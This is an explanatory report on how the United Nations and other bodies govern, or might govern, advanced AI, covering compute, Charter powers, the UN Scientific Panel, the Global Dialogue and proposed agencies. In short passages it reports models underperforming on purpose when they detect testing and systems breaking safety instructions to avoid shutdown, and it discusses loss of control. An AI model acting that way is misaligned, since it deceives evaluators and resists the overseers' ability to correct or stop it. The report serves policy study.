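# A United Nations Role in Governing Advanced AI Development

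## What is being governed, and what powers does the United Nations have?

The United Nations (UN) is an organisation of 193 states, founded in 1945 to keep international peace and give governments a place to work on shared problems. Public figures including António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, have called for an international body to oversee advanced AI. Advanced AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and their successors, which official texts often call frontier AI. The policy analyst Nabil noticed in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* that people who call for such a body often have quite different ones in mind, with some picturing inspectors and others a shared laboratory. Choosing between them requires knowing what there is to oversee and what the UN can oblige anyone to do.

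### How companies build advanced AI

An AI model of this kind is a very large collection of numbers that together turn an input, such as a question, into an output. Developers train the model by adjusting those numbers until the outputs are good. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes the two stages of training, and was written from inside Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. In pretraining, the model gets better at predicting text, and so at compressing the information in it. In reinforcement learning, developers reward good results, and the model learns to solve science problems, write code and act as a helpful assistant.

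Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (single additions or multiplications) used to train a model. For leading models, it is around 10^25 or 10^26. A chip performing 10^15 operations a second without pause would take about 3,200 years to perform 10^26 operations, while a hundred thousand such chips would take about twelve days. Developers therefore train their models in data centres, buildings that hold tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Each chip draws about as much power as a microwave oven.

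Very few firms can make those chips. TSMC makes nearly all of the leading ones, mostly in Taiwan, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI. Three companies make most of the fast memory the chips need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. China's Huawei has a separate supply chain, but Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts its 2026 output at less than 4% of Nvidia's, measured in computing power. The United States and its allies restrict exports to China at several points along this chain. Even so, Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in about a third of China's AI compute by the end of 2025.

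People use AI in nearly 150 countries, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* (2026), but the hardware is much more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates from customs and production data that 72% of the AI compute chipmakers have shipped since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's calculations from a dataset that misses some owners.

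The companies that train models do not always own the chips they use, though. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers were using in December 2025, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. OpenAI was using about 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. A rule for data-centre owners and a rule for model developers would therefore apply to different sets of companies, and a regulator who wanted to see a whole training run would need both rules.

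Governments have mostly defined advanced AI by the amount of compute used to train it. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), the reasoning was that larger training runs had produced more capable models, and that greater capabilities bring greater risks because many of them are useful to attackers as well as honest users. The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and a US framework used a threshold of 10^26, according to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025).

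The 10^26 threshold is becoming a less reliable way to identify frontier models. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He credited better algorithms for much of the recent progress, and said that the company had recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June. The final training run also accounts for only part of the compute used in development. Epoch AI estimates that most of the compute OpenAI devoted to research and development in 2024 went into experiments.

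The comparison with nuclear technology comes up in almost every discussion of a UN role. Nabil thinks the comparison is poor because the scarce inputs to AI are largely digital (data, algorithms, know-how) and much easier to get than fissile material. The chip figures count against this for the frontier in 2026, since the hardware comes from a handful of factories and is mostly in two countries. McCandlish's disclosure supports Nabil's view, because every gain in efficiency lets someone with fewer chips reach the same capability.

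### Harms that cross borders

The case for governing advanced AI internationally rests on harms that cross borders, since governments could leave purely domestic harms to national law.

One risk is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot stop or correct it. The worry has grown because developers now use AI to build AI, a practice that Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes as increasingly common. Kaplan writes that developers must avoid letting systems improve themselves without human oversight, given how unsure researchers are about alignment (making a system's aims match those of its makers). Anthropic sells such systems, so it has inside knowledge but also a commercial stake in how governments respond to its warnings. The risk is international because software moves across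 networks, and people in a country with no AI industry would bear the results of a failure they had no say in.

Misuse is the more familiar danger. In the declaration from the 2023 AI Safety Summit, governments named cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation as areas where general-purpose AI could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm" (quoted in Natorski, 2025, *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*). Someone in one country can use a model from another country to attack a third. But misuse happens after training, so oversight of development affects it only indirectly, by controlling which capabilities exist and who can obtain them.

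The remaining harm comes from competition between states, and it can occur even if no model malfunctions or is used by criminals. Governments may come to believe that whoever leads in AI will dominate the rest, and then cut corners on safety to stay ahead or sabotage a rival who is pulling away. That belief is common in policy circles. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, with Teddy Tawil, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, argues that AI infrastructure will shape the global balance of power and that democracies have little time to pull ahead. The paper is evidence of how strategists think, but it doesn't show that a conflict will come. A state can do something at home about unsafe or misused models, but it cannot end a race by itself except by dropping out.

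Governments disagree about how serious the risks from AI are. Nabil contrasts AI with nuclear proliferation, which the United States, Russia and China all regard as harmful, and expects that any organisation with a broad mandate over long-term AI risk would struggle even to agree on priorities.

### What the UN's organs can do

The United Nations gets its legal powers from its Charter, which governments signed on 26 June 1945. The Charter creates six principal organs. One of them, the Trusteeship Council, supervised territories on their way to self-government and has no bearing on AI.

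The General Assembly includes every member state, each with one vote, and takes important decisions by a two-thirds majority. Under Articles 10 to 14 of the UN Charter, it may discuss anything within the Charter's scope, expressly including disarmament, and recommend what states should do. States are not legally bound to follow these recommendations, but they must pay their share of the UN's budget, which the Assembly approves and divides among them. A member that falls two full years behind on its payments normally loses its vote in the Assembly.

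The Security Council has fifteen members, and all UN members agree under Article 25 of the Charter to carry out its decisions. Its strongest powers are in Chapter VII. Once the Council determines that a threat to the peace exists (Article 39), it may order measures short of force, such as cutting trade and communications with a state (Article 41), or use military force if those would be inadequate (Article 42). The Charter does not define a threat to the peace, so its text would not stop the Council from deciding that an AI training run is one. The target state could not object that the matter was domestic, because Article 2(7), which protects domestic affairs, makes an exception for Chapter VII enforcement.

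The obstacle is the Security Council's voting rule. A substantive decision needs nine votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it. A party to a dispute must abstain from votes on peaceful settlement under Chapter VI, but not from votes under Chapter VII, so a permanent member can veto Chapter VII measures against itself. According to Epoch AI's figures, about 82% of recent AI compute is in the United States and China. The Council could impose an AI rule on nearly every state, but either of these two could veto a rule that would bind it.

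The Secretary-General runs the UN's staff but cannot order governments to do anything. Article 99 allows the Secretary-General to bring any matter that may threaten peace to the Security Council. Otherwise, the Secretary-General mostly convenes meetings, makes proposals and carries out tasks assigned by the other organs. The Economic and Social Council, with 54 elected members, can commission studies, draft conventions and call international conferences. The International Court of Justice decides legal disputes between states and gives advisory opinions. If the losing state ignores a judgment, the winner can take the matter to the Security Council, where the veto applies again.

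States that want binding rules without the Security Council have to write a treaty, and a treaty binds only the states that join it, a principle codified in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. The UN Charter makes one exception, for its own amendments. An amendment binds every UN member, including those that voted against it, once two thirds of the members have adopted and ratified it. The two thirds must include all five permanent members of the Council, so any one of them can block an amendment.

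Treaties also bind companies only through governments. OpenAI cannot join a treaty, so the United States would have to join and then pass or apply domestic law to bind the company. Natorski finds that companies and civil society take part in many international discussions of AI, but states still set the agenda, negotiate the text and decide how to implement it.

### How states create a new body

The quickest way to create a UN body is by a vote in the General Assembly, which may set up the subsidiary organs it needs under Article 22. No parliament has to ratify the decision, and no state can veto it. The Assembly created the UN's scientific panel on AI by resolution. But such a body has the same limits as the Assembly, so it can ask a government for information and the government can decline. The Security Council has a similar power under Article 29 if its permanent members agree, and it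 can give the organs it creates Chapter VII authority, as it did with the commission it sent to disarm Iraq in 1991.

A specialised agency, such as the World Health Organization, takes longer to create. The UN can start the negotiations under Article 59, but states must agree on a separate founding treaty, and each decides whether to join. The agency then signs an agreement with the Economic and Social Council, and the Assembly must approve that agreement. Article 57 describes these agencies as working in "economic, social, cultural, educational, health, and related fields". An AI agency concerned with development or technical standards would fit that list easily, but one that looked for dangerous projects inside powerful states would fit less well.

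Governments faced this problem before when they set up the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It too has its own treaty, but its agreement with the UN put it in a different category from the specialised agencies. IAEA's *The Texts of the Agency’s Agreements with the United Nations* (1959) contains the terms, which took effect on 14 November 1957. The UN recognises the agency as an "autonomous international organization". The agency must "consider" UN resolutions about its work, but need not obey them. It reports to the Assembly every year, supplies information to the Security Council on request, and must report any non-compliance with its safeguards to both. Negotiators argued over the wording of the agency's role. An early draft made it "primarily responsible" for international work on peaceful atomic energy, but they removed "primarily" and settled for a note on the record that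 the agency would have the leading position in the field.

Those negotiators had time because nuclear power was still small. In 1958, when the agency had 68 member states, the world had 750 megawatts of nuclear power capacity, according to the IAEA. As a rough comparison, OpenAI's computers alone drew 1,900 megawatts at the end of 2025.

Nabil would create no new body for now and put AI programmes inside existing agencies, each with a narrow subject. This suits technical standards and advice to poorer countries, which are among his main examples. It does not cover frontier AI development fully, since no existing UN agency has a mandate to inspect a training run.

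### Five functions under one word

"Governance" can refer to any of five activities, which call for very different powers.

| Function | What it involves | Example outside AI | Who can perform it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing evidence | Experts judge what researchers know and how sure they are | The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | A panel under an Assembly resolution, or any agency |
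| Convening states | Governments meet to negotiate | The 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro | The Assembly, the Economic and Social Council, the Secretary-General |
| Setting standards | Governments or experts write common rules | International Telecommunication Union standards for networks | A specialised agency; the Assembly for voluntary rules; a treaty or the Security Council for binding ones |
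| Verifying compliance | Inspectors or analysts check whether members keep their promises | IAEA safeguards on nuclear material | A body with rights of access under a treaty or a Security Council mandate |
| Enforcing | Someone imposes a cost on a violator | The Security Council's 1990 trade embargo on Iraq | The Security Council, or states acting on their own |

Popular proposals often fail to distinguish these. Altman has favoured something like the IAEA, whose distinctive work is verification. Rishi Sunak, as British prime minister, proposed something like CERN, the European laboratory where states pool money for particle physics. CERN does not carry out inspections. Natorski cites a survey by Maas and Villalobos that sorted 47 proposed institutions under seven functions. Two of these, joint research and the sharing of benefits, also don't involve checking what others are building.

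The most important distinction is between verification and enforcement, because an agency can be good at verification and have almost no power to enforce. If IAEA inspectors find that a state has broken its commitments, the agency can withdraw its own assistance, and it reports the case to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto a response. An AI agency built on the same model would have the same limits, and they would matter more because the states most important to inspect are the ones with vetoes.

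The absence of some states also weakens certain functions more than others. A scientific panel can still read published research from a country whose government ignores the panel, and a voluntary standard can spread through trade to countries that never endorsed it. Verification suffers more because inspectors have no right to enter a country that has not joined the agreement, so members learn mainly about one another.

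## What international oversight of AI exists today?

As of December 2026, no international body has the right to inspect the training of an advanced AI model. UN member states have created two bodies for AI since 2023: a scientific panel and a yearly meeting. Both are based on General Assembly resolutions, so they can request information but cannot demand it. Outside the UN, there is one treaty and a larger number of networks, declarations and voluntary commitments with overlapping memberships.

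### How the UN took up AI

UN Secretary-General António Guterres mentioned AI in his first speech at the opening of the General Assembly, in 2017. Only two other leaders used the term that year, he recalled in a 2026 speech (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). In October 2023 he appointed the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence to advise on how the world should govern the technology. Its 39 experts came from government, business, universities and civil society, and served in a personal capacity. Their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (September 2024), gives the view of a majority, and no member had to endorse every point.

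The Advisory Body made seven recommendations: an international scientific panel, a twice-yearly policy dialogue, an exchange for technical standards, a network to build skills in poorer countries, a global fund, a framework for data, and a small AI office inside the UN Secretariat. It did not propose an agency with inspectors, so governments did not have to remove one in negotiation. Its members wrote, however, that states might eventually need an institution with powers to monitor, verify and enforce if the risks became more serious.

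On 21 March 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 78/265, drafted by the United States, without a vote. The resolution encourages states to promote "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, help developing countries share in its benefits, and respect human rights when they use it. China sponsored a resolution on building AI capacity in developing countries, which the Assembly adopted on 1 July 2024, also without a vote. Both resolutions are recommendations and exclude military AI.

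On 22 September 2024, three days after the Advisory Body published its report, governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology annexed to the broader Pact for the Future. In it they decided to set up a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI. Working out the details took another eleven months, with Spain and Costa Rica leading the talks. Resolution 79/325, published as the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), set out those details. States adopted it on 26 August 2025, again without a vote, according to the UN General Assembly record.

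The resolution is more modest than the Advisory Body's plan. The Dialogue meets once a year instead of twice, for no more than two days. The Secretariat must support both bodies "within existing resources", so governments voted them no new money. The Assembly instead invites voluntary contributions from states, companies and foundations, and the UN must make these contributions public. The Advisory Body's other recommendations have moved more slowly. In July 2026 Guterres said that more than 20 states had nominated centres for the capacity-building network, and that he would soon send the Assembly his proposals for a fund.

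### The Scientific Panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. Resolution 79/325 required the Secretary-General to publish an open call with stated criteria and then recommend a list to the General Assembly, which appoints the members. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could affect their judgement, and members must keep these disclosures up to date. The UN received more than 2,600 applications (United Nations, 2026). The 40 members come from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States.

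The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. They chose Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award for helping develop modern AI, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize.

States had adopted the founding resolution without a vote, but when the list of members came before the Assembly in February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote. It called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the meeting summary, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2. Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. Ukraine supported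 the Panel but objected to the expert Russia had nominated, citing the expert's links to Russian state institutions. The members serve from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029.

The Assembly was able to create the Panel and appoint its members over the objection of the United States, the country with the most computing power. Two American scientists serve on the Panel, but the Assembly could not make the US government cooperate.

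The Panel's task is to synthesise existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. It must produce one summary report a year, may add shorter thematic briefs, and can update the Assembly up to twice a year. It may consult outside experts informally. The resolution does not entitle it to enter a laboratory, test an unreleased model or read a company's records, so it depends on developers' publications and outside researchers' findings for its knowledge of advanced AI.

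The Panel's mandate has two explicit limits. First, its reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it can describe a problem and the available options but cannot tell governments which to choose. Second, both the Panel and the Dialogue must keep to "the non-military domain", which the Panel reads as also excluding military-related misuse of chemical and biological technologies. A training run funded by a defence ministry would fall outside the Panel's remit, even if the resulting model were much the same as a commercial one.

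Governments approve the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's summaries for policymakers line by line, but resolution 79/325 gives them no say over the AI Panel's text. This makes the process faster and prevents diplomats from changing the findings, but it also means that no government has accepted the findings as its own. The United Kingdom's delegate urged the AI Panel's members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports and handling disagreements. Some critics remained doubtful after the first report appeared, including Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, who published *The UN scientific panel on AI's preliminary report does not establish its independence* in Tech Policy Press in July 2026.

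### What the Panel found

The members wrote their first assessment in about a month and a half and released it on 1 July 2026 as the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). Ressa told a United Nations press briefing that the data ran to May and that the text was the minimum that 40 scientists could agree on. The most contested claims had needed the most evidence to be included. The report is therefore likely to understate what some members believe, and it will soon be out of date.

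The Panel reports that 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters was in the United States in 2025, 15% was in China and 10% was in the rest of the world. This count would omit any cluster that a government had kept secret, which matters for oversight. Epoch AI's estimate of chip shipments measures something slightly different but gives a similar picture. American institutions produced 59 notable models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and everyone else 13. Private companies made 91% of notable models, so firms make most decisions about safeguards and release.

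The Panel describes steep gains on tests that researchers had designed to be hard. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. On FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, it rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. The Panel also cites a study in which the length of software tasks that leading systems could complete doubled every four to seven months.

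The findings about measurement are the most relevant to a future agency, because its inspectors would need to find out what a model can do. Companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share. The Panel contrasts this with medicines and aircraft, which independent bodies assess to common standards. Better access would solve only part of the problem. A model may have memorised the answers to a public test during training, and many tests are now too easy to separate a very capable model from an even better one. Some models can detect when they are being tested and might then perform below their real ability, with or without instruction from a person. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with tools and little supervision, are harder still to assess, because their behaviour depends on their surroundings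 and on the other agents they encounter.

The Panel lists partial remedies. Testers can watch a model carry out realistic tasks instead of answering questions, although such tests cost more to build. Researchers can examine a model's internal activity for signs of dishonesty, but for a closed model they need deep access from the developer. Regulators can also track incidents after release. The Panel judges that developers can do almost nothing to prevent misuse of models whose weights (the numbers that make up the model) anyone can download, because users can retrain the model and the developer cannot take it back. An international rule about such models would have to apply before release.

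Bengio said there are no known technical guarantees that AI will follow instructions. The Panel reports laboratory cases in which systems broke their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. These experiments show that such behaviour can occur, but not how often it would occur in ordinary use. The Panel says catastrophe may follow if capabilities keep advancing faster than risk management.

The Panel's members could not draw confident conclusions about how far AI raises the risk of a deliberate pandemic, or about its effect on employment. They counted over 40 types of governance instrument, most of them at the company level, and found little evidence about whether these work. They describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence to act, but by the time it is clear, acting may be too late. The United Nations (2026) expects the Panel's first comprehensive report in 2027.

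At the press briefing, just after the US government had lifted a hold on Anthropic's newest models, a reporter from Al Jazeera asked why the Panel had not recommended an international body to examine models before release. Bengio answered that recommendations were not the Panel's job, and later added that making them would politicise its work and damage its ability to provide evidence. Ressa said the prescribing would happen at the governments' meeting in Geneva the following week. The Panel did come close to one recommendation, calling a UN-based platform "one promising option" for continuous talks between developers, governments and scientists.

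### The first Global Dialogue

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Guterres spoke of 193 nations taking part, but the organisers' page, the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, reports delegations from 163 countries. More than 60 ministers and over 1,000 organisations from industry, civil society and research attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The Panel cites a UN trade body's finding that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions of AI governance. For many of these countries, the Dialogue was their first chance to take part.

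Before the Dialogue, its organisers spent six months gathering more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a briefing for the Brookings Institution, note that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. This complicates any attempt to turn the Dialogue into a forum for controlling advanced AI. Most governments at the meeting have no advanced AI developers to regulate, and they want chips, skills and data from the UN.

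Guterres opened the meeting with several non-binding proposals. He asked for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks. He also proposed an AI Child Safety Pledge, under which companies would test any system that children can access, block and report sexual images of children, and connect children in distress to human help. He wanted companies to disclose the environmental footprint of their systems too.

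Under resolution 79/325, the Dialogue ends with a summary by its two co-chairs, who in 2026 were the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. Governments do not negotiate or sign it. The abstract, published as UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, lists four areas of "emerging convergence": AI has great promise and wide-ranging implications; divides in computing power, data and skills determine which countries benefit; developers and governments must protect human rights, and children in particular, throughout a system's life; and no government or company can govern AI alone, and the UN offers a distinctive place to convene. Hardly any delegation would disagree with these points, which is why they could appear as convergence. The list does not include a common baseline for advanced AI or a way to check that it is met.

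UN agencies launched an improved online catalogue of their AI work, with more than 1,000 entries. The United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* reports that this work is scattered, with only 87 of 623 capacity-building initiatives across 66 UN entities involving more than one entity.

The Dialogue also produced an approach that delegates called a "Dialogue of Dialogues", in which the UN would link existing initiatives and leave regulation to others. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) finds the approach useful for countries outside the great-power rivalry, but states that it cannot impose binding constraints on the United States or China. Costa Rica suggested shared terms, comparable risk categories and compatible incident reports as a first target for 2027. Countries that describe AI accidents in the same way can learn from each other's records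 without accepting each other's laws.

In the closing session, one co-chair described the remaining gap as one of "practical mechanisms" and relayed a challenge to return in 2027 with named, supported commitments. Participants in a Brookings discussion two weeks later were mildly positive. Several welcomed the Panel's report for taking the UN beyond capacity-building into safety and security, but others found the talks abstract and the way forward unclear. One thought the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing bodies.

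The next Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs, the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and of South Korea, have a harder task than their predecessors because the resolution requires them to hold consultations among governments and agree on "common understandings" about priorities. No further session is guaranteed. The Assembly may decide whether and how to continue both bodies when it reviews the Global Digital Compact in its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. As Chatham House points out, a new Secretary-General could not abolish the Dialogue, since the Assembly created it, but could give it less attention.

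### The Security Council's debates

The Security Council can make decisions that bind states. It has discussed AI repeatedly since 2023, but those discussions have produced no binding rule on AI development.

The British foreign secretary, James Cleverly, chaired the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI in July 2023. China said there that AI should not become a "runaway horse", and the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people, according to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*. In December 2024, Secretary-General António Guterres urged the Council to act decisively on international guardrails and warned about the consequences of delay, according to Global Issues' *Humanity’s fate can't be left to algorithms, UN chief tells Security Council* (2024). At an open debate in September 2025, speakers called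 AI a "double-edged sword" whose misuse, especially by armed forces, could threaten humanity's existence, according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’*.

The tone became more urgent in September 2026, when executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face (a company that hosts AI models for download) addressed the Council. Bengio warned its members about AI that operates outside human control, which he said no country could contain alone. *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (The News International, 2026) reported that the United States rejected international controls, while China called for shared governance. Either country can veto a binding measure, so US opposition ruled one out for the time being.

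Even a non-binding text takes effort to agree on. Earlier that month the Council was due to adopt a presidential statement on terrorism, which all fifteen members must accept. The talks had reportedly been tense, partly over language about new technology (Global Issues, *Security Council LIVE*, 2026). The members' interests are unusually close on terrorists' use of AI, so agreeing to limits on their own laboratories would be far more difficult.

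On 24 November 2026, Guterres spoke at a Council debate on resolving conflicts in an age of rapid technological change. He asked for common baselines for frontier systems, common methods to evaluate and verify risks, and a multilateral framework backed by "credible and independent oversight", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He had made the requests for baselines and verification in almost the same words in Geneva in July. He named the Dialogue and the Panel as the means of achieving these goals, but neither can compel anyone.

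He also spent much of the speech on military uses of AI, including target selection and a possible link to the command of nuclear weapons, and renewed his call for a treaty on autonomous weapons. The Dialogue and the Panel are not allowed to address those subjects. Assembly bodies therefore cover civilian AI, while the Security Council is free to take up military AI but cannot agree to act. Guterres acknowledged in Geneva that civilian and military AI are hard to separate, saying that the same models and chips had moved onto the battlefield.

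### Bodies outside the UN

Much of the practical work on advanced AI happens in groups smaller than the UN. The Panel describes these groups as thematic, partial and ad hoc, but some have technical staff and company contacts that the UN lacks.

**National AI safety institutes.** Several governments have set up offices that test advanced models. In November 2024, Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union formed a network of these offices. China was not a founding member. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. They run joint tests and compare methods, but the network has no right of access to any model, so each institute makes its own arrangements. The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has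 had testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024 and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to Tanner and colleagues. A presidential order of June 2026 created a separate voluntary scheme in which developers give the US government up to 30 days of access before release. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing.

**The OECD and the Global Partnership on AI.** The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is a group of 38 mostly wealthy democracies that produces statistics and policy standards. Its AI Principles, which governments adopted in 2019 and revised in 2024, are recommendations. The Global Partnership on AI, founded in 2020 to connect experts and governments, merged with the OECD's AI work in 2024. It includes some countries outside the OECD, such as India and Brazil. China belongs to neither. The OECD keeps a database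 of AI incidents and runs a reporting framework for the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies. Participating companies publish answers to a common set of questions about how they manage risk. The G7 updated the framework in May 2026, but Tanner and colleagues observe that its leaders did not mention it in their June summit texts.

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature on 5 September 2024. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union signed that day. The treaty binds only signatories that ratify it, and it takes effect only after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members. Parties must keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and report to a conference of the parties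 on what they have done. They have some choice in how they apply the treaty to private companies. The treaty exempts national defence, lets parties exempt activities that protect national security, and generally does not cover research and development on systems that are not yet available for use. Because training a model is development, this last exemption excludes most of what an overseer of advanced AI would want to examine.

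**The AI summits.** Britain hosted the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed on a declaration on AI risks. Meetings followed in Seoul in 2024, Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026. The series has no treaty, secretariat or permanent membership, and each host sets the agenda. Its most durable results have been by-products of the meetings. At Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish plans for handling severe risks, and governments agreed to connect their safety institutes. The Bletchley summit led to an expert assessment, also chaired by Bengio. The UK government published an early version as the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, and the full edition came out in January 2025, over a year before the UN appointed its own Panel. Agreement among the governments has been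 harder to sustain, and the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the Paris declaration.

On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the text has no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The alerts could be useful even without them, because a warning from one laboratory helps the others that receive it. The testing promise is weaker, since each signatory can decide when testing is appropriate.

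**The White House accord.** On 29 September 2026, AI companies and President Trump signed voluntary commitments called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The accord is a national arrangement, with no foreign government as a party, but it matters internationally because the signatories include most of the leading developers and the audits would generate the kind of records that an international agency might one day ask to see. Its value will depend on what the auditors can inspect and who will read their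 findings.

### Which of them can verify or enforce?

No arrangement focused on AI gives one state the right to check another's laboratories. The closest thing to verification is checks on companies. National institutes test some models, and auditors are to examine six firms, but each developer has agreed to this and could in principle withdraw. The Security Council could order inspections and punish a refusal, but any permanent member could veto the order.

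The European Union is the only partial exception, and its oversight is regional. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, evaluate those models, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. American and Chinese companies are subject to these powers because they want European customers. The powers would not cover a model that a government built for its own use, or one that its developer kept out of Europe.

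The table sets each arrangement against the five functions of governance.

| Arrangement | Assessing evidence | Convening states | Setting standards | Verifying compliance | Enforcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Scientific Panel | Yes, civilian AI only | No | No | No | No |
| UN Global Dialogue | Hears the Panel's report | Yes, all UN members | Not yet; priorities due in 2027 | No | No |
| UN Security Council | Hears briefings | Yes | Could bind states; has not for AI | Could send inspectors; has not for AI | Could impose sanctions, subject to veto |
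| Safety institutes' network | Yes, joint tests | Members only | Shared testing methods | No; national institutes test by agreement | No |
| OECD and Global Partnership | Yes | Members and partners | Voluntary principles | No; companies report on themselves | No |
| Council of Europe convention | No | Conference of the parties | Binding on parties once in force | Parties report on themselves | No international penalties |
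| AI summits | Through the expert report | Yes, by invitation | Voluntary pledges | No | No |
| Paris Call | Shared incident alerts | Six countries | Voluntary pledges | Outside testing "where appropriate" | No |
| White House accord | No | No | Minimum controls due in January 2027 | Auditors hired by the companies | No |
| EU AI Act | Yes, through EU experts | EU members | Binding in the EU market | Yes, for companies in that market | Fines on companies |

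## What new international bodies have been proposed?

Nobody has yet created an international body that can inspect or stop the training of an advanced AI model, but many people have designed one. The table lists nine designs, ordered roughly by how much each could make a state or a company do.

| Proposal | Who would belong | What would set it in motion | Strongest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridgetown framework | All UN members | Nothing specified | Independent evaluation of advanced models |
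| Finnish and Norwegian Call | UN members | A model crosses a capability threshold | A meeting of governments |
| Former Assembly presidents' plan | UN members | A warning from an observatory | Certification, and perhaps an agency |
| UN-centred platform | UN members | A risk that experts rate as systemic | A coordinated pause in experiments or deployment |
| Certification of countries | Any state that passes an audit | A failed audit | A trade ban on AI products and chips |
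| "IAEA for AI" | States that accept inspectors | A project passes a size or capability threshold | Inspection and limits on deployment |
| "NPT for AI" | Leading AI states and states that forgo frontier AI | A state breaks or rejects the bargain | Denial of chips |
| MIRI draft agreement | The United States and China, then others | A large training run or an unregistered cluster | Force, as a last resort |
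| MSADS | Many states | Dangerous development | A halt |

### Talks, and a body that calls meetings

António Guterres made the mildest of these proposals on 23 November 2026 at a Special Summit on AI Safety, which Barbados and the UN hosted in Bridgetown. More than 250 delegates from governments, technology companies, safety bodies, universities and civil society attended, according to 谭 (2026), in the Chinese news report *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* ("Guterres calls for a multilateral framework for AI risk management").

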